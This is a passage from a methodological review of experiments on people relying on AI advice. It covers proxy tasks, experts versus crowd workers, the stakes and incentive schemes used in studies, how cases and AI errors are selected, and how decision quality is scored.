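| Right answers overall | 64% | 64% | about 74% | about 73% |
| Right answers when the AI was right | | | 78% | 81% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | | | 63% | 48% |

People preferred explanations based on examples when they had to predict the AI's decision, and explanations based on ingredients when they had to judge the meal themselves. A designer who relied on the proxy task of predicting the AI would have been wrong about which explanation users would like. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

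They attribute this to mental effort. Participants in the proxy task had to study the explanations, and preferred the kind they found less demanding. In the actual task they could ignore the explanations, and a list of ingredients may have made the AI look competent even to people who didn't check the list. In a third study, 11 people did the actual task while thinking aloud, which forced them to pay attention, and eight of them preferred examples, as in the proxy task. This is consistent with the mental effort account, but 11 people are too few to confirm it.

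The last row of the table, however, shows that participants accepted 52% of the AI's wrong recommendations with ingredients but only 37% with examples. The explanation that people preferred in the actual task therefore left them more open to the AI's errors, and a designer who followed the preferences from the proxy task would have picked the better explanation for catching mistakes. This may be luck, since participants' scores in the proxy task did not show the difference. It is still a good reason to measure decisions rather than infer them from preferences in either kind of task.

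The two groups also differed in more than the question they were asked. Only the proxy-task group knew the true fat content, only the actual-task group saw the AI's recommendation, and the explanations were worded slightly differently. The experiments show that results from a proxy task can fail to carry over to the actual task, but they don't show which of these differences was responsible.

It isn't clear how many studies use proxy tasks. Salimzadeh and colleagues give the figure as 14% in their results but 25% in their discussion, which would be about 18 or 32 of the 127 papers, and they don't explain the discrepancy. Either way, most studies ask participants to make the decision themselves. Those decisions aren't necessarily realistic, since finding the way out of a maze also counts as an actual task.

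### From an artificial task to practice

An artificial task can establish that a mechanism exists. It can also refute a general claim, because one good counterexample is enough, even from an artificial setting. The maze experiments refute the claim that explanations never reduce overreliance, and the apartment experiments refute the claim that showing people how a model works can only help them.

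The size of an effect depends on choices that the researchers made, such as the AI's accuracy. In the fake-review experiment, telling people that the AI was 87% accurate raised their accuracy by 12.7 percentage points. If this came entirely from greater agreement with the AI, agreement rose by about 17 points. By the earlier formula, the same rise in agreement with an AI that was right 60% of the time would have added only about 3.4 points of accuracy, roughly a quarter as much.

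The mazes have a similar limit. Overreliance fell to zero when the line turned blue where the AI had made a mistake, but a real system that could mark its own mistakes so reliably could usually avoid them. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were ideal. Most explanations of real predictions, such as highlighted words or patches of an image, show what influenced the AI but not whether it was right.

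An effect may even reverse outside the laboratory, because several mechanisms can operate at once. An explanation on a radiologist's screen might make the AI's mistakes easier to catch but also distract the radiologist from something odd in the scan. The maze and apartment experiments make both effects plausible but don't show which would matter more. To find out, researchers would need to measure how long radiologists take to read a scan alone, how long they take to check the AI's explanation, and how often the explanation reveals an error. If checking takes as long as reading the scan, the maze results give little reason to expect explanations to help.

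## Who takes part and what is at stake for them

Participants in these studies seldom have professional training in the decisions they make. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers. The clearest exception was a study of medical diagnosis. Lai and colleagues also wrote in 2021 that many tasks require expertise but experts seldom take part.

Lay people can be suitable participants. Lu and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether reviews were positive or negative, and argue that these workers are a good match for people who label data with an AI system's help, even in their tendency to hurry. The task was also hard enough for advice to matter, since crowd workers in a pilot study were right only 64% of the time.

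Some studies give participants a task that is normally someone else's job. Raees and Papangelis judged that 45% of the studies they reviewed used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Only about half of those 22 studies acknowledged the limits of using lay people and unfamiliar tasks.

### Experts and lay people on the same task

Researchers can measure how much the choice of participants matters by giving different groups the same cases. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, did this with 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific. Participants read a tutor's response to a student who had just solved a maths problem, and judged whether the praise was effective. Effective praise mentions the student's effort, for example, instead of just saying "good job". Two experienced tutors had labelled the responses, and a learning scientist had settled their disagreements.

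Everyone first completed a short lesson on effective praise. They then judged 20 responses without AI and 80 with GPT-4's advice, which came in four versions with different explanations. The researchers selected responses so that the advice was right 80% of the time. The figures below for judgments made with AI are averages over the four versions.

| | Tutors | Lay participants |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
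| Right answers with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Right advice rejected | 18.1% | 10.8% |

Lay participants followed the AI more than tutors did, so they overrelied on it more and underrelied on it less. Over all five versions, including the one without AI, lay participants were right 74.7% of the time and tutors 71.2%. The tutors were no better at telling good advice from bad. They rejected wrong advice about 1.7 times as often as right advice, compared with 1.9 times for lay participants. With an AI this accurate, either group would have had to reject wrong advice more than four times as often as right advice to be right more often than the AI.

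The lay participants' higher score therefore depends on the AI's accuracy. If each group kept rejecting advice at its same rates, tutors would score higher only with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. It is also uncertain whether the AI helped lay participants more, because the difference between the two groups' gains was not statistically significant.

Participants would have made many of the errors that the table counts as accepting wrong advice even without AI. Without it, tutors got 52% of the same cases wrong and lay participants 54%. Wrong advice raised the error rate by about 18 percentage points for tutors and 26 for lay participants, and these increases are a better estimate of its influence.

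Without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than lay people at this task, perhaps because the lesson taught everyone what they needed to know. They were also much younger (22 on average, compared with 39), which might affect how people respond to AI. The experiment suggests that people with professional training may resist advice even when they have no better judgment to put in its place, but it can't show how specialists who outperform lay people would respond.

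Experts and lay people sometimes respond to advice in similar ways. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) reports several experiments in which lay people used advice to the extent that they thought its source was good at the task. Once they decided to use the advice, it made little difference whether it came from a person or an AI. Dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion behaved similarly. The tutoring experiment suggests, however, that lay participants are a worse guide to how often professionals will accept advice than to this general pattern.

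### How many tasks are high-stakes?

Lai and colleagues say that most studies focus on high-stakes domains, but Salimzadeh and colleagues classified most tasks as low-stakes. Lai and colleagues go by domain, and treat law, medicine, finance and education as mostly high-stakes, while Salimzadeh and colleagues judged each task separately. Predicting house prices, for example, belongs to finance, a high-stakes domain in the first review, but the second review lists it as low-stakes.

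The two reviews' figures are also closer than their wording suggests. In the catalogue by Lai and colleagues, 34 of the 73 papers (47%), not quite "most", use a task from one of those four domains. Salimzadeh and colleagues classified 39.7% of tasks as high-stakes and another 5.4% as having both high-stakes and low-stakes versions, for a total of 45%. The similarity is partly coincidence, because the reviewers would have sorted some tasks differently. For example, judging the nutritional content of food is outside the four domains, but Salimzadeh and colleagues list three such studies as high-stakes, even though they describe a nutrition task as low-risk elsewhere in the same paper.

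Salimzadeh and colleagues had to make most of these judgments themselves, because 67.7% of the studies did not say what the stakes were.

| | High | Low | Both | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| According to the studies themselves | 18.3% | 8.6% | 5.4% | 67.7% |
| After the reviewers classified the rest | 39.7% | 54.8% | 5.4% | |

Researchers seem more willing to mention stakes when they are high. They stated the stakes for almost half of the tasks classified as high-stakes, but for only about one in six of those classified as low-stakes. A reader who relied on these statements would overestimate the share of tasks that are high-stakes.

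Neither review measures what participants stand to lose. A crowd worker may lose ten cents or nothing for a bad decision, whether the task is predicting bail outcomes or picking a song. Some researchers raise the stakes by changing the scenario. In a study that Salimzadeh and colleagues describe, participants decided whether to approve requests to run software on company computers. A hacker was targeting them in the high-stakes version, while in the low-stakes version they were told that good performance would earn them an invitation to a party. A threatening scenario may make people more careful, but it adds no real loss if they decide badly.

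### Why vulnerability matters for trust

The case for giving participants something to lose comes from the definition of trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) starts with trust between people. People trust someone if they believe that person will act in their interest and they accept being vulnerable to that person's actions. By analogy, people can trust an AI system only if it might do something they would regard as bad for them. If a bad outcome is impossible, or they don't care about it, they have no need for trust.

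One example is an AI system that scores people's credit. A loan officer who uses it risks lending to someone who doesn't repay, while an applicant risks being refused a loan they deserve or being charged too much interest. The stakes therefore depend on both the task and who is using or affected by the system.

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust. The same applies if participants are already confident of the answer, because they don't depend on the AI. Jacovi and colleagues also compared seven datasets commonly used to study explanations of language models, and considered only two or three suitable for studying trust. The others had texts that took too little effort to read or tasks with no serious consequences. The comparison was rough because they estimated effort from the length of the text.

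*Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) argues that a survey in a laboratory study with no incentives or risks measures confidence rather than trust. According to *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022), misplaced trust must have some negative consequence, and participants must know about it.

As Lai and colleagues summarize the argument, researchers can study trust only in high-stakes scenarios. Jacovi and colleagues instead want researchers to check that participants see some of the AI's possible actions as bad for themselves and regard both good and bad outcomes as realistic. A bail task with fixed pay could fail this test despite its serious subject, while a hotel-review task might pass if participants could lose enough money.

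The argument still allows researchers to study reliance without stakes, since they can record whether someone accepts advice even if nothing depends on it. Evidence is mixed on whether people behave differently when they have something to lose. In the maze experiments, higher pay for right answers reduced overreliance. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) quotes another study in which the amount at stake had no effect on lay people's trust in a model. That study tested only a limited range of amounts, which may have been too small to make anyone feel vulnerable.

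### Framing pay as a loss

People tend to dislike losing money more than they like gaining it, so a small possible loss might create more pressure than an equal possible gain. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, used this idea in an experiment on fake hotel reviews. Crowd workers judged 16 reviews, and answered each one before and after seeing an AI system's advice. One group received fixed pay. The other group was told that wrong answers would reduce a bonus, by an amount that depended on the review:

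- For eight high-stakes reviews, the bonus started at $2 and each wrong answer cost 80 cents.
- For eight low-stakes reviews, it started at $1 and each wrong answer cost 10 cents.

Participants would lose the whole high-stakes bonus after three mistakes, but would keep 20 cents even if they got all eight low-stakes reviews wrong. The first experiment had 85 participants after exclusions. A second, with 76, added highlighted words to explain the advice.

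Haduong and Smith measured how often people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the advice was wrong. The table compares each version with fixed pay.

| | Switching to right advice | Resisting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only, high stakes | More often | No clear difference |
| Advice only, low stakes | No clear difference | Less often |
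| Advice with explanation, high stakes | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Advice with explanation, low stakes | No clear difference | Less often |

Haduong and Smith conclude that people use AI advice more appropriately when the stakes are high. Compared with fixed pay, however, high stakes reduced only underreliance, and that reduction was no longer clear when participants saw explanations. Overreliance looks lower under high stakes mainly because it rose on the low-stakes reviews.

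The improvement was also tiny, with an effect size of 0.023 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation between the groups. A difference that small could not be statistically significant among 85 people, so Haduong and Smith presumably counted every judgment separately. This makes the result look more certain than it is, because judgments by the same person tend to be alike.

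Putting bonuses at risk did not improve decisions overall. In the first experiment, participants changed 16.3% of their answers when their bonus was at risk and 11.6% with fixed pay, but their final accuracy was 49% and 48%, about the same as chance. Improvement was difficult because Haduong and Smith chose reviews so that half of the AI system's advice was wrong, although the system was 86% accurate in testing.

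The experiment also can't separate the effect of the loss framing from the effect of paying for performance, because no group had the same bonus framed as a gain. Participants may not have felt much pressure either. Someone guessing at random had only about a one-in-seven chance of keeping any of the $2, which could discourage people from trying. In the end, everyone received the same $5 bonus, so the threatened losses mattered only to participants who believed in them.

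Haduong and Smith rejected about 75% of submissions because people failed attention checks, were distracted or used AI to write their answers. The remaining participants were probably unusually careful. If stakes mostly affect careless people, the screening could have hidden a larger effect.

Losing a bonus may also be a poor substitute for being responsible for a decision. Haduong and Smith cite a survey of managers by Gazit and colleagues, in which the pressure of responsibility led to less appropriate reliance on AI. The managers described what they would do, so their real behaviour might differ. Still, a study that pays for accuracy could lead researchers to expect better reliance on AI where responsibility would make it worse.

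### What researchers pay for

Kaur and colleagues examined how researchers pay participants in 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions, all using crowd workers and published up to November 2023.

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 97 |
|---|---|
| Base pay | 83 |
| A bonus | 52 |
| Using incentives for a particular purpose | 36 |
| How incentives may have affected the results | 12 |
| How the researchers explained the pay to participants | 5 |
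| Nothing about incentives | 8 |

Most researchers don't explain how they decided what to pay participants, though a few refer to the minimum wage or the platform's recommended rate. Bonuses usually reward accuracy. In one study, participants earned $1 for taking part and another $5 if they got more than 65% of their answers right. In another, they gained 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Some researchers check one randomly chosen answer and pay a bonus if it is right.

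A $5 bonus for reaching a target score could encourage different behaviour from a payment for each correct answer. Someone who expects to score close to the target, at about 65%, has a strong reason to work harder for the bonus, but someone who expects to score 50% or 90% has little. A payment for each correct answer gives everyone the same reason to try on every case. Two studies with the same average pay can therefore put participants under different pressure, and readers can't assess that difference if a paper reports only the average.

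Participants also need to understand the payment scheme and believe in it. In one of the five papers that discuss this, the researchers explained that honest risk estimates would pay best and tested participants on the rule before the task. In another, the researchers said that at least the top half of participants would earn a $2 bonus, but paid it to everyone. Crowd workers who learn that everyone gets the bonus may ignore such incentives in later studies.

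Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers design incentives in five steps:

1. Decide what the incentives are for, such as encouraging effort or simulating stakes.
2. Set fair base pay, taking account of the task's difficulty and the time it takes.
3. Decide whether to offer a bonus, what it should reward and how to calculate it.
4. Ask participants whether the pay seemed fair and motivated them.
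5. Consider how the scheme may have affected the results.

They also provide a template for reporting these choices and a public collection of schemes from earlier papers.

Kaur and colleagues apply the steps to the trip-planning experiment described earlier, which two of them had helped to run. Participants received £8 an hour plus 20p for each accurate answer. They earned £8.44 an hour on average, so the bonuses added only about 5% to their pay. Kaur and colleagues considered a larger reward for right answers when the AI was wrong, which would discourage people from following it blindly. They decided against it because it would have changed how people normally rely on AI, which the experiment was meant to measure.

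Researchers who use money to create stakes face this dilemma. A hospital doesn't pay doctors a bonus for catching an AI system's errors, so doctors in a study that does may be more vigilant than they would be at work. The framework makes researchers think about such problems, but there is little evidence yet that it leads to better studies. Kaur and colleagues tried it on two published papers without rerunning either experiment.

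### Many crowd workers or a few experts

Researchers with a limited budget often have to choose between many crowd workers on a simple task and a few experts on a realistic one. The main advantage of crowd workers is that a larger sample gives more precise estimates. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged 309 participants.

Suppose that researchers show an explanation to half of their participants and compare the two halves' accuracy. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, roughly as in the tutoring experiment, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

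$$1.96 \times 10 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of people in each half. With 300 crowd workers, the margin is about 2.3 percentage points. With 30 specialists, it is about 7.2. An explanation that improved accuracy by five points would probably show up clearly in the first study but not in the second. Researchers can get more out of a small group by having each expert judge some cases with the AI and others without it, as in the 2026 experiment on fetal heart recordings.

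Recruiting more crowd workers makes a study's results more precise, but only about crowd workers. Such results are enough to support claims about people without training, and they can help researchers discard weak designs before asking for specialists' time.

A study of a few experts doing a realistic task can provide evidence about how professionals use a system, and may reveal problems that a simple task would miss. Sivaraman and colleagues note that many AI systems designed to give clinicians a second opinion fall short outside the laboratory. But a small expert study can usually compare only one or two designs, and may not show why one worked better. A sensible compromise is to compare several designs with crowd workers, then test the most promising one with experts. Giving both groups some of the same cases would show whether they respond to advice differently.

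Even experts don't face real stakes in a study. A radiologist who misreads an old scan harms no patient and won't have to explain the mistake to anyone. Having participants justify their decisions to a senior colleague might come closer to the pressure of the job than a cash bonus would.

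## Selecting cases, setting the AI's errors and scoring answers

Two studies with the same task and AI system can reach different results because the researchers picked different cases. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes its selection in unusual detail. The study used Raven puzzles and logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. In a Raven puzzle, the participant works out the pattern in a grid of shapes and picks the missing panel from eight options. In both main experiments, each participant answered ten hard questions, which the researchers had chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

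Cohen and colleagues collected hard questions, checked which ones the AI got wrong, and assembled a set with the mix of right and wrong AI answers they wanted, without altering the answers. The Raven puzzles included some that most participants in an earlier experiment had failed. Students working without AI got only 24.6% of the final ten right, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing.

Advice can make a difference on hard questions, because people who can solve a puzzle at once have no use for an AI. The selection also guarantees enough AI errors to study. DCNet, a neural network and one of the two AI systems for the Raven puzzles, answers 87.9% of a standard test set correctly. It would make an average of 1.2 errors on ten random puzzles, and about 28% of such sets would contain no errors. The researchers could not have measured overreliance for participants who got those sets,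 but every set they used contained four errors.

This selection makes the AI look weaker than it is. DCNet was right on 60% of the selected puzzles, far below its usual accuracy. Choosing puzzles that people had failed also exaggerates the benefit of its advice, as with the difficult medical cases.

An unrepresentative sample of cases can change which design looks better. Suppose researchers compare two ways of displaying advice. With display A, people accept 90% of the right advice and correct 20% of the wrong advice. With display B, they accept 75% and correct 50%.

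| AI's accuracy on the cases | People's accuracy with display A | People's accuracy with display B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 65% |
| 90% | 83% | 72.5% |

Display B does better in a study with selected cases, but display A would do better in normal use if the AI's usual accuracy is 90%. The two displays tie when the AI is right two thirds of the time. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the two rates separately, as Cohen and colleagues do, and calculating what they imply at the AI's usual accuracy. That calculation assumes people treat advice the same way however often it is wrong. This is doubtful, because someone who has just seen several errors will probably check more carefully.

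### Why better models make selection harder

The more accurate an AI system is, the more cases researchers need before they see it fail. To expect four errors in a random sample, they need 20 cases if the AI is right 80% of the time, 40 if it is right 90% of the time and 400 if it is right 99% of the time. Answering 400 law-school questions is too much for one participant, so researchers who study a strong model have to deliberately select cases it gets wrong. A set in which the 99% accurate system is wrong on four cases out of ten would contain errors at 40 times their normal rate.

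When participants in a study meet an AI error every few cases, they have good reason to keep checking the AI's answers. They may therefore be much more alert than real users, who may stop checking if they meet an error only once in a hundred cases. The study could then understate how often people accept a very accurate system's rare mistakes.

Faulty answer keys also become a bigger problem. If 1% of the labels in a dataset are wrong and the AI makes genuine mistakes on another 1% of cases, about half of its apparent errors are correct answers that the key marks wrong. A researcher who collects these errors without checking them would include many mislabeled cases in the study, and would count participants who agreed with a correct answer as overreliant.

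### Order and long runs

The order of the cases affects what participants expect of the AI. Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which early mistakes made people sceptical and less willing to use good advice later. Randomising the order for each participant stops one unlucky sequence from distorting the average, but each person's first impression still depends on the cases they see first.

The number of cases affects both the step count in Salimzadeh and colleagues' complexity scores and how much effort participants make. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* lists seven well-known papers that found overreliance, in which each participant worked through 20 to 50 cases. Zhang, Tong and colleagues suspected that these long runs were part of the cause, because tired people may stop thinking and copy the AI.

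One study had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options, with a simple model's prediction on the screen. Every block of five biographies contained exactly one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track overreliance over time. Among people who did all 50 in one sitting, the fitted trend in overreliance rose from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the last, while the time they spent on each biography fell from about 25 to 11 seconds. Practice could explain why they answered faster, but not why they became more willing to accept wrong predictions.

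Other participants did the blocks as ten short sessions, at least an hour apart. If fatigue were the cause, they should have relied on the AI less, but they didn't. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the short sessions didn't make the study less tiring, since participants complained about how many there were. People may also come to trust an AI more as they use it. The experiment had only 47 people across four groups, too few to tell which explanation is right.

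A study's length affects its overall result less than the rise from 47% to 60% suggests. On the same trend, average overreliance would be about 49% in a study that stopped after 20 biographies and 53% in one that used all 50. Length matters more if researchers show one kind of advice in the first half and another in the second, because they could mistake the drift for a difference between the two kinds of advice.

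Cohen and colleagues tried to limit fatigue in their earlier Raven experiment by ending each block of up to eight puzzles once a participant's first answers had differed from the AI's four times. This provides enough disagreements without a long session. But participants answer fewer puzzles if they often disagree with the AI, and a block that stops early always ends on a disagreement, so the average over all puzzles gives disagreements too much weight.

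### Repeated exposure

Hospitals and courts may need to know about changes over a long run, because their staff will use a system for years. In July 2026, Wang and Baiocchi recommended that researchers measure these changes rather than average over them. Besides the immediate and habituation effects described earlier, they define a skilling effect, which is how much better or worse people do after losing the AI than people who never had it.

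The immediate and habituation effects of advice can be opposite. If advice harms decisions at first but helps later, users need practice before they handle real cases. If it helps at first but the benefit fades, they may need refresher training, or advice only on the cases where it is most useful. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing users to find out why a benefit fades, since those who have begun to copy the AI need different help from those who have begun to ignore it.

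A common design can't separate these effects. Researchers often decide at random, case by case, whether a participant sees the AI's advice, as in the fetal heart experiment and the simulated consultations in the healthcare section. Each participant therefore sees the advice on some earlier cases but not others. Suppose that doctors agree with an AI on 70% of cases when they first use it and on 90% once they have had it for every case. If researchers toss a coin for each case, the doctors will have had the AI for about half of their earlier cases. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias (a tendency to go along with a machine), they would then agree with it on about 80%, so the experiment would miss half of the increase.

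Wang and Baiocchi's staggered design, described earlier, avoids this by assigning each person a whole history of AI access. This "stepped double wedge" needs a larger sample. A trial with $T$ points in time has $2T$ possible histories, so it needs at least that many participants, and more for precise estimates. With 50 points, it needs at least 100 people, which is easy with crowd workers but hard with radiologists. If only the overall effect matters, it is more efficient to give half of the participants the AI throughout and the other half no AI.

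### Real and simulated advice

Researchers who can't find enough real errors can invent them by simulating the AI. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 7 used a simulated AI and 15 used actual models. Like Lai and colleagues, they caution that a simulated AI may behave differently from a real one, and they add that people may respond to it differently.

Researchers have simulated several kinds of error. In the maze experiments, the AI chose a wrong exit at a fixed rate. In the nutrition experiments, it misread photos, mistaking apples for avocados, and in the hiring experiment, it favoured one racial group. Raees and Papangelis also describe work on faulty explanations, where an AI can give the right answer for a wrong reason. Participants need different skills to catch each kind, so researchers can learn little about the others from a study of one kind.

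Researchers can easily make invented confidence scores too helpful, as in the résumé example. Cohen and colleagues used a real model's probabilities for the law-school questions and found that the model often gave its wrong answers probabilities close to 100%.

Using a real model doesn't guarantee realistic errors either, because the model may be out of date. The real models that Raees and Papangelis list are mostly conventional ones, such as logistic regression and small image or text classifiers. Their mistakes may be quite different from those of the language models people now use. Researchers can instead pick errors from a current model's real output, as Cohen and colleagues did with ChatGPT-5 on the law-school questions. The mistakes are then genuine, and only their frequency is artificial. For most questions about overreliance, this is a better compromise than inventing errors.

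### Errors on easy and hard tasks

Current AI systems sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard, a pattern researchers call the jagged frontier. If errors on easy tasks put people off more than errors on hard ones, a study's results can depend on which tasks the researchers have the AI get wrong. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people react this way, using a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions.

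The 577 American participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, which were either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best bid is whatever the chance is worth to the participant. The last column below shows the reward multiplied by the success rate that participants had seen.

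| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Reward × success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People bid less after seeing more failures, as Anthis and colleagues expected, but the bids fell by only 6 cents while the value in the last column fell by 20 cents. Participants may have reacted too weakly to the tool's record. But they also had to write the instructions themselves, and may have doubted their ability or disliked the effort. The last column is therefore only a rough guide to what they should have bid.

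The placement of the failures made no significant difference to bids, which averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger gap, partly because earlier studies had found that people judge a system less accurate when it fails at something easy. Participants' stated expectations of AI did fall more after easy failures.

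Anthis and colleagues suggest that people don't mind an odd pattern of errors if they can recognize it. Participants watched the ten diagrams in order of difficulty, so both patterns were easy to spot. Scattered errors might have put them off more. An exploratory analysis also found that people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones.

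The experiment measured whether people would choose to use a tool before seeing its output, not whether they would notice a wrong answer. Difficulty should greatly affect whether they notice, because people are likely to know the right answer to an easy question. A researcher who puts the AI's simulated errors on easy cases will therefore probably find less overreliance than one who puts them on hard cases, even if the two simulated systems are equally accurate.

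### Measures that depend on the sample

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, the most common measure. Thirteen reported overreliance, which researchers calculate in more than one way. Zhang and colleagues divide the number of wrong predictions that people accepted by the total number of wrong predictions. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that takes the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the advice, and divides it by the number of cases where the first answer and the advice differed, including those where the advice was right.

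With that second formula, the score depends on how many errors the researchers selected. Suppose a participant's first answer differs from the AI's on 20 yes-or-no questions, the AI is wrong on 4 of these, and the participant gives in on 2 of the 4. Overreliance is 2 out of 20, or 10%. If the AI had been wrong on 10 of the 20 and the participant had again given in on half of its errors, overreliance would be 25%. Dividing by only the number of questions the AI got wrong gives 50% in both cases, so it is the better measure for comparing studies with different samples of questions.

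### What makes a decision good

All of these measures compare answers with what turned out to be true. But a sensible decision can turn out badly, as with the loan to a borrower who later falls ill. Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2025) that researchers should judge a decision against the best choice a person could have made with the information they had. They define a decision problem by five parts, shown here for someone deciding whether to book a flight.

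| Part | Symbol | Flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain state | $\theta$ | Whether the flight will be delayed |
| Signal | $v$ | The AI's prediction |
| Actions | $a$ | Book or don't book |
| Data-generating model | $\pi(v,\theta)$ | How often each prediction goes with each outcome |
| Scoring rule | $S(a,\theta)$ | What each choice pays for each outcome |

A rational person first uses the signal to work out the probability of each state:

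$$q(\theta) = \frac{\pi(v,\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi(v,\theta')}$$

They then choose the action with the highest expected score:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{\theta} q(\theta)\,S(a,\theta)$$

Suppose booking scores 10 points if the flight is on time and −30 if it is delayed, and not booking scores 0. If the chance of delay is 0.3, booking scores $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 30 = -2$ points on average, so the best choice is not to book, even though the flight will probably be on time. For any chance of delay $p$, booking scores an average of $10(1-p) - 30p = 10 - 40p$ points, so it is better than not booking only if $p$ is below 0.25.

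The 0.3 has to come from somewhere. Suppose that the AI has made predictions for 100 similar flights, with these results.

| AI's prediction | Flights | Delayed | Chance of delay | Average value of booking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | −2 | Don't book |
| On time | 80 | 4 | 0.05 | +8 | Book |

The AI is right on 82 of the 100 flights. A participant who sees only its predictions should follow all of them, which earns 640 points. But that participant also accepts all 18 wrong predictions, so their overreliance would be 100% by the usual measure. Participants cannot achieve perfect accuracy or earn the 900 points available to someone who knows every outcome in advance. Hullman and colleagues found that researchers rarely compare participants' scores with the best they could have achieved.

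Participants also need the right information, or their mistakes may come from the instructions rather than their judgment. Suppose a participant who books loses 15 points for a delay instead of 30. Booking is then the best choice whenever the chance of delay is below 0.4, which it is even when the AI predicts a delay. But a participant who has been told only that the AI is 82% accurate might reasonably think that a predicted delay is 82% likely, and decline to book.

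### How often participants had enough information

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 of the studies in the survey by Lai and colleagues. In seven, researchers collected only perceptions or judgments of taste. The researchers in the other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as overreliance.

| Did participants have enough information to find the best choice? | Studies |
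|---|---|
| Yes, in every version of the experiment | 7 |
| Yes, but only in some versions | 3 |
| No | 25 |
| The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell | 4 |

Only 10 of the 39 studies (26%) therefore gave participants enough information to support such a conclusion in at least one version. Only seven studies scored answers by the same rule that determined participants' pay, and 14 paid everyone a flat rate. Participants on a flat rate may reasonably choose to hurry through the cases to save time.

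Researchers also often told participants how accurate the AI was on a large test set, then showed them cases where its accuracy was different. Selecting cases by whether the AI got them wrong creates this mismatch. Raising the rate of disease in a medical test set creates a similar mismatch if doctors judge the scans by the rate they know from work.

These counts cover papers from 2018 to 2021, so current practice may be better. The two researchers who classified the studies divided the work instead of each checking every study, though they discussed the difficult ones together.

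When participants do have the information they need, researchers can ask what caused a poor decision. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four causes. In the flight example, someone may start with a wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the AI's prediction, fail to adjust their estimate correctly, or know that the chance of delay is 0.3 and still book. A clearer display would help someone who misreads the prediction, but not someone who knows the risk and books anyway. One way to separate these causes is to ask participants for the probability of delay as well as their choice, and to pay them for the probability using a rule that rewards honest answers, such as the Brier score that Green and Chen used.

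### Real decisions are rarely so clear

Travellers don't have a table of payoffs, and people at work often disagree about what a good decision is. In a 2023 blog post with an early version of the definition, Jessica Hullman wrote that some researchers avoid defining decision quality because they think it would make a task less realistic. One reader asked whether people who make critical decisions ever use such a framework. Hullman knew of few organizations that evaluate human decisions this way, but replied that her argument was about what researchers need in order to learn from experiments.

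The 2025 paper answers the objection about realism more fully. A real traveller may study a flight carefully because they have an important meeting, but participants in an experiment have no such meeting. If researchers leave the goal vague, participants guess what the researchers want instead of taking on the traveller's goal, and their guesses differ.

Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary study of election forecasts. Participants see a forecast, decide whether to vote, and earn money if their candidate wins a simulated election. The researchers don't mention that the simulation ignores participants' votes. Some people will assume that their vote counts and others won't, so if two groups shown different charts of the forecast vote at different rates, confusion about the rules might be the reason. Calling one group's decisions "better" would make no sense, because voting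 is free and doesn't affect who wins.

Participants may also know things the researchers never told them. Hullman and colleagues suggest collecting each person's prediction before showing the AI's, and treating it as part of the signal. Participants then choose between their own prediction and the AI's, and researchers can calculate the best choice from how often each is right.

Their standard still allows plenty of research on loosely specified tasks. A randomized experiment can show that advice raised accuracy, even if participants never learned how the researchers would score their answers. Researchers can also watch how professionals make decisions and ask what they are trying to achieve. But they can't conclude that people decided badly if those people had no way of knowing what a good decision was. That seems right, so many published rates of overreliance are better read as measures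 of how often people accepted the AI's errors than as evidence of poor judgment.

Decisions such as bail are harder to score, because any scoring rule has to state how bad it is to detain someone needlessly. Choosing one value for this harm and telling participants about it makes the task well defined, but the study may then be testing obedience to a value that many judges reject. Researchers can instead report how the conclusion changes with the value, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did with the Dane County trial.

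## Whether a result on one task holds on another

Researchers can check whether a finding depends on the task by running the same experiment on several tasks, or by pooling many experiments and looking for patterns. Both methods have trouble separating the effect of the task from the effects of other factors that change with it.

### One experiment, several tasks

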